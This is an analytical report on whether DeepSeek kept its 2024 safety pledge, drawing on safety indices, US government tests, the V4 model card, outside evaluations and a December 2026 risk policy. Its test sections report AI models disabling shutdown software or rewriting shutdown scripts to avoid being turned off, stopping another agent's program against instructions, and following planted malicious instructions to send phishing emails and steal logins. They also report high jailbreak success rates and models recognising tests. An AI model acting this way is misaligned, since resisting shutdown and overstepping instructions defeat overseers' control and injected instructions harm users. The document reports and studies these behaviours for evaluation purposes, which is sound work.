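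For many of these indicators, a company also earns the point by stating that it does not have the measure. DeepSeek would have scored for announcing that it had no risk thresholds or no whistleblower policy. Its zeros therefore reflect what it did not disclose, and it may have had some of these measures internally. This makes the index a poor guide to DeepSeek's safety, though a good guide to whether it kept its promise of transparency.

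At least one zero looks too harsh. Stanford CRFM found no disclosed protections against attacks on DeepSeek's own products, although the *Nature* supplement describes the keyword filter and the review by V3. The scorers used the same supplement as a source on training data. Correcting this would add one or perhaps two points and would not change the overall assessment. DeepSeek could also have raised its score by taking part, since Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher.

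The Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 index covers more than disclosure. The institute collected evidence on eight companies up to 8 November and sorted it into 35 indicators in six areas. Eight outside experts graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. DeepSeek received a D overall (1.02, where an A is 4.0) and ranked seventh, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

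DeepSeek's best grade was a C- for information sharing. It received a D+ for current harms, Ds for risk assessment and governance, and Fs for safety frameworks and for its plans to control future AI that could threaten humanity. The F for safety frameworks reflects that DeepSeek had not published one, but the pledge does not require it to. The D for risk assessment is more relevant to the pledge, because that area covers tests for dangerous capabilities and testing by outsiders.

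In the summer edition, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025, DeepSeek had received an F and a score of 0.37. DeepSeek's own conduct may explain some of the improvement. The winter edition noted that its employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks and that the company had helped to write standards for them. But the institute also changed its method. It gave the reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer, and it dropped an indicator based on the Cisco test, which R1 had failed completely. It also added two reviewers, including Yi Zeng, one of the leaders of CnAISDA. The individual grades are confidential, so it is impossible to tell how much any of this mattered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists DeepSeek as again among the companies with failing grades in the July 2026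 edition.

The index is also an imperfect measure of DeepSeek's own promises. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators cover whether a company joined particular schemes, including the Seoul Commitments, for which the Future of Life Institute marked DeepSeek as "Not Signed". Another covers whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The AIIA pledge earns no credit under any of the ten.

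### The American government's tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and announced the results on 30 September 2025. The DeepSeek models were the original R1; its May update, R1-0528; and V3.1. The American models were Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss.

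NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI used a well-known technique that a developer could have prepared for, whereas Cisco's program had searched for an attack that worked on each prompt.

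CAISI also tested agents by planting malicious instructions in the material they were working with. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those based on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAICT had dropped agents from the pledge's research commitment two months before these results came out.

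CAISI's assignment was political. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and its announcement opens with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". The announcement gives equal prominence to DeepSeek's costs and its repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives, which have little to do with the pledge. The jailbreak result is still credible, because it agrees with Cisco's findings and with DeepSeek's admission in *Nature* that R1 was vulnerable. Open weights alone may not explain the gap between DeepSeek and the American models, since gpt-oss also has open weights, but the announcement combines the American models into one figure and does not show gpt-oss's separate result.

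This test matters to the pledge mainly because it covered R1-0528. DeepSeek had little time between signing the pledge and releasing the original R1, but it released R1-0528 on 28 May 2025, four months after Cisco published its results. The pledge's promise of rigorous testing also covers updates. Either DeepSeek's tests still missed a common jailbreak, or the company knew about the weakness and released the update anyway.

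## Model card, outside tests and a risk policy in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, sixteen months after it signed the pledge. The model came in two sizes, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, and DeepSeek published a model card for both three days later.

### The V4 model card

DeepSeek (2026) arranged the card under five headings: general information, model properties, distribution and licences, use, and data. According to the card, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token (a unit of text), and it can take in a million tokens at once. Its intended uses are "question-answering scenarios and general agent tasks". The data section covers public and licensed sources, the removal of personal information and the anonymising of user input, much as DeepSeek's 2025 explanation of its training methods did.

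The card gives no safety test results and has no section on limits or risks. The only tests it mentions are checks on the training data, in a passage about personal information. It leaves out hallucination, which DeepSeek had listed as a limitation in 2025, and the jailbreak risks that the company had acknowledged in *Nature*. The card refers readers to the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for technical requirements but not for safety information.

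As with R1, the terms of service cover only people who use DeepSeek's own service, in this case through its API, which connects other software to the models it hosts. The downloaded weights come only with the MIT licence.

The layout resembles the documentation form in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the two share rows such as "Technical means for model integration". DeepSeek does not mention the form, so the connection is only an inference. If DeepSeek did follow the form, that may help explain the omissions, since such forms are mainly used to tell regulators and other developers what a model is and how to build on it.

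DeepSeek's model card explains what the model is suitable for, as the company promised, but it doesn't cover the model's limits and risks, which the company also promised to explain. Warnings in a service agreement could still satisfy the pledge, but they would not reach people who use only the downloaded weights.

Other Chinese developers rarely publish safety results either. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 of the models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

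These totals cover all nine companies, so they do not show DeepSeek's share. They are also only a rough guide to compliance with the pledge, since many of the releases may predate it and two of the nine companies, Moonshot and StepFun, did not sign it. Companies may also have run tests that they kept private. Still, with only nine results at launch out of 857, a signatory could publish almost nothing and remain well within the industry's normal practice.

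### What outside testers found

The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (11 May 2026) that attackers had bypassed V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area it tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cisco and the American government had found the same pattern in R1.

Two Chinese groups tested later versions in the autumn, and both found improvement. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October. Fangcun studied whether the model, when acting as an agent, goes beyond its instructions, evades human oversight or improperly influences people. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios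 involving blackmail and dangerous tools.

When warned of a shutdown, the model nevertheless disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another task, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, although it had been instructed not to interfere. Fangcun received no money or special access from DeepSeek, which makes it the more independent of the two testers.

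DeepSeek itself commissioned the other test, from Concordia AI, which had praised the pledge in 2025. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, compares an updated V4-Pro with the April version and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings.

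Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. The model could help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make it easier to do certain laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Concordia AI also found that safety had "improved substantially" since April.

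Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences undid much of that improvement, lowering its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

The shutdown results show a similar gap, with the model rewriting shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The 40% figure is close to Fangcun's 39%, but the groups tested different models under different conditions, so the similarity means little.

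Both groups warned that the models often seemed to recognise they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this frequently on its shutdown benchmark and advised caution in interpreting the result. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or take the scenario less seriously, so the measured rates could be too low or too high. They are weak estimates of how often a model would resist shutdown in ordinary use, but the comparison with and without guardrails is still informative.

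DeepSeek went beyond the pledge by paying for an outside assessment that it could not control. But the model's name appears to contain an August date, and the assessment came out more than three months after it, so it can't show that DeepSeek tested this version rigorously before release.

### How the December policy works

On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia AI's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks". According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), the company uses this term for what others call frontier risks and describes the policy as its internal framework for assessing and managing them.

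The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means changing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example through deception. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

程 (2026) gives the most detailed press account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, published by the technology outlet Zhidongxi. In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Ability and inclination are separate questions because a model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so.

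Because safeguards depend on how people will get the model, DeepSeek assesses its hosted services and its open weights separately, and approval for one does not carry over to the other, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before it releases any weights, the company must test the model in all four areas without its hosted service's guardrails, according to 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026).

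DeepSeek then places the model at one of three levels in each area. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the frontier models that other companies offer only through controlled services.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
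| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | Red-line analysis shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee approves |

A red line marks a risk the company will not accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk remaining after safeguards. The policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so DeepSeek's outside assessor also helped write the standard behind the policy. An evaluator with no part in the standard would be a useful second check, though the overlap doesn't discredit the assessment.

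At L2, DeepSeek must favour safeguards that still work after release, which in practice means those trained into the model, and must consider releasing the model in stages. Its risk estimates record each harm's severity and likelihood, the uncertainty of the estimate, and what the model adds to the existing danger, both alone and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It may pause, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

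An ethics committee oversees all this. It must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee may also invite outside experts when necessary.

Suppose DeepSeek builds a model that is weaker than the best open-weight models in three of the areas but as good as the best closed models at cyberattacks. It would be at L1 in those three areas and L3 in cyberattacks. DeepSeek sets each level separately and does not use an overall ranking, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out, so the three low levels would not offset the high one. Because the weights contain all of the model's abilities, the cyberattack result would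 decide whether DeepSeek could publish them.

The company would test the model without guardrails, estimate the remaining cyber risk and compare it with the red line. If the risk was far enough below the line, the company would record this internally and the committee could approve the release. If not, DeepSeek would have to keep the weights private but could still offer the model through its website and API under a separate approval, because guardrails would work there. It could also train away some of the model's hacking skills and test it again. If the new version fell below the best open-weight model, it would be at L1 everywhere. But somebody might later restore the skills through further training, much as DeepSeek had warned in *Nature* that people could remove R1's protections.

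Setting the levels by comparison has a reasonable basis, since one more model adds relatively little danger if people can already download an equally capable one. But when a rival releases a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. If several companies followed the same rule, the least cautious of them would set the level for all. DeepSeek's estimate of cumulative risk could correct for this, but the published descriptions of L1 don't require a red-line analysis.

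Concordia AI's results suggest that the strictest rules might have had little effect on DeepSeek's recent models. The August V4-Pro was below the best open-weight models in every area, so it would probably have been at L1 in all of them. Its weakness against jailbreaks would not have raised its level, because the levels depend on what a model can do. The applicable safety assessment might still have stopped the release, but the press accounts do not include its pass mark.

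### The policy and the promises of 2024

The policy makes the pledge's vague promise of safety teams somewhat more concrete. DeepSeek had not previously described a body that decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the committee's approval is now a formal condition at L2 and above. Its members come from inside the company, including the teams that build and sell the models. Press accounts do not name them or say whether the safety members could block a release that the others wanted.

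DeepSeek had also promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" without indicating what a baseline was. The three levels and the red lines could plausibly serve as these baselines. They bring the company closer to the Seoul Commitments by tying a severe risk to a decision not to release. The Seoul Commitments also cover development, whereas the reported consequences in DeepSeek's policy mostly concern release.

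DeepSeek has advanced most on open releases, where the pledge asked only for "appropriate safety measures". It now accepts that some models may be too dangerous to release as open weights, and has committed to testing them as outside users would run them. 程 reports that the licence and terms of use are to cover the harms in the policy, but V4's weights are currently under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use. DeepSeek would have to change the licence or add separate terms, and it is unclear which it intends.

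DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and a technical report where appropriate. Each card must state the model's known limits, confirm that the company has assessed it under the policy, name the risk areas, summarise the test results, including those of any outside tests, and give the reasons for the release. The V4 card of April would fail this standard on nearly every point related to safety. This is the easiest part of the policy to verify, because anyone will be able to check the next card against the list.

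Outsiders will find the most important decisions much harder to check. DeepSeek chooses the comparison models and the tests, and judges how close a model is to a red line. It records the safety margin at L3 internally, so the public may learn that a margin exists without learning its size or how the company measured it. The accounts of the policy mention no independent auditor and no penalty if DeepSeek ignores its own rules, and the pledge has neither.

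The overlap does not show that the pledge led to the policy. 程 and 刘 both connect the policy with recent steps by OpenAI and Anthropic to slow some of their work for safety reasons. European regulation is another possible influence, since "systemic risk" is the European Union's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. The policy also covers loss of control, which CAICT dropped from the revised pledge in July 2025.

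Early press reactions were cautious, except for a ChinaTechNews headline that called the new tests "brutal". That seems too strong, since the policy allows DeepSeek to release a model at L1 without the committee's approval. 程 called the text only a starting point and asked whether DeepSeek would keep testing without guardrails, how it would quantify the safety margin, and whether it could contain risks that appeared after a release. 刘 doubted whether companies would follow their own rules when safety conflicted with commercial interests. For DeepSeek, which is known for open weights, that conflict would be sharpest at L3, where the policy might require it to withhold its best model.
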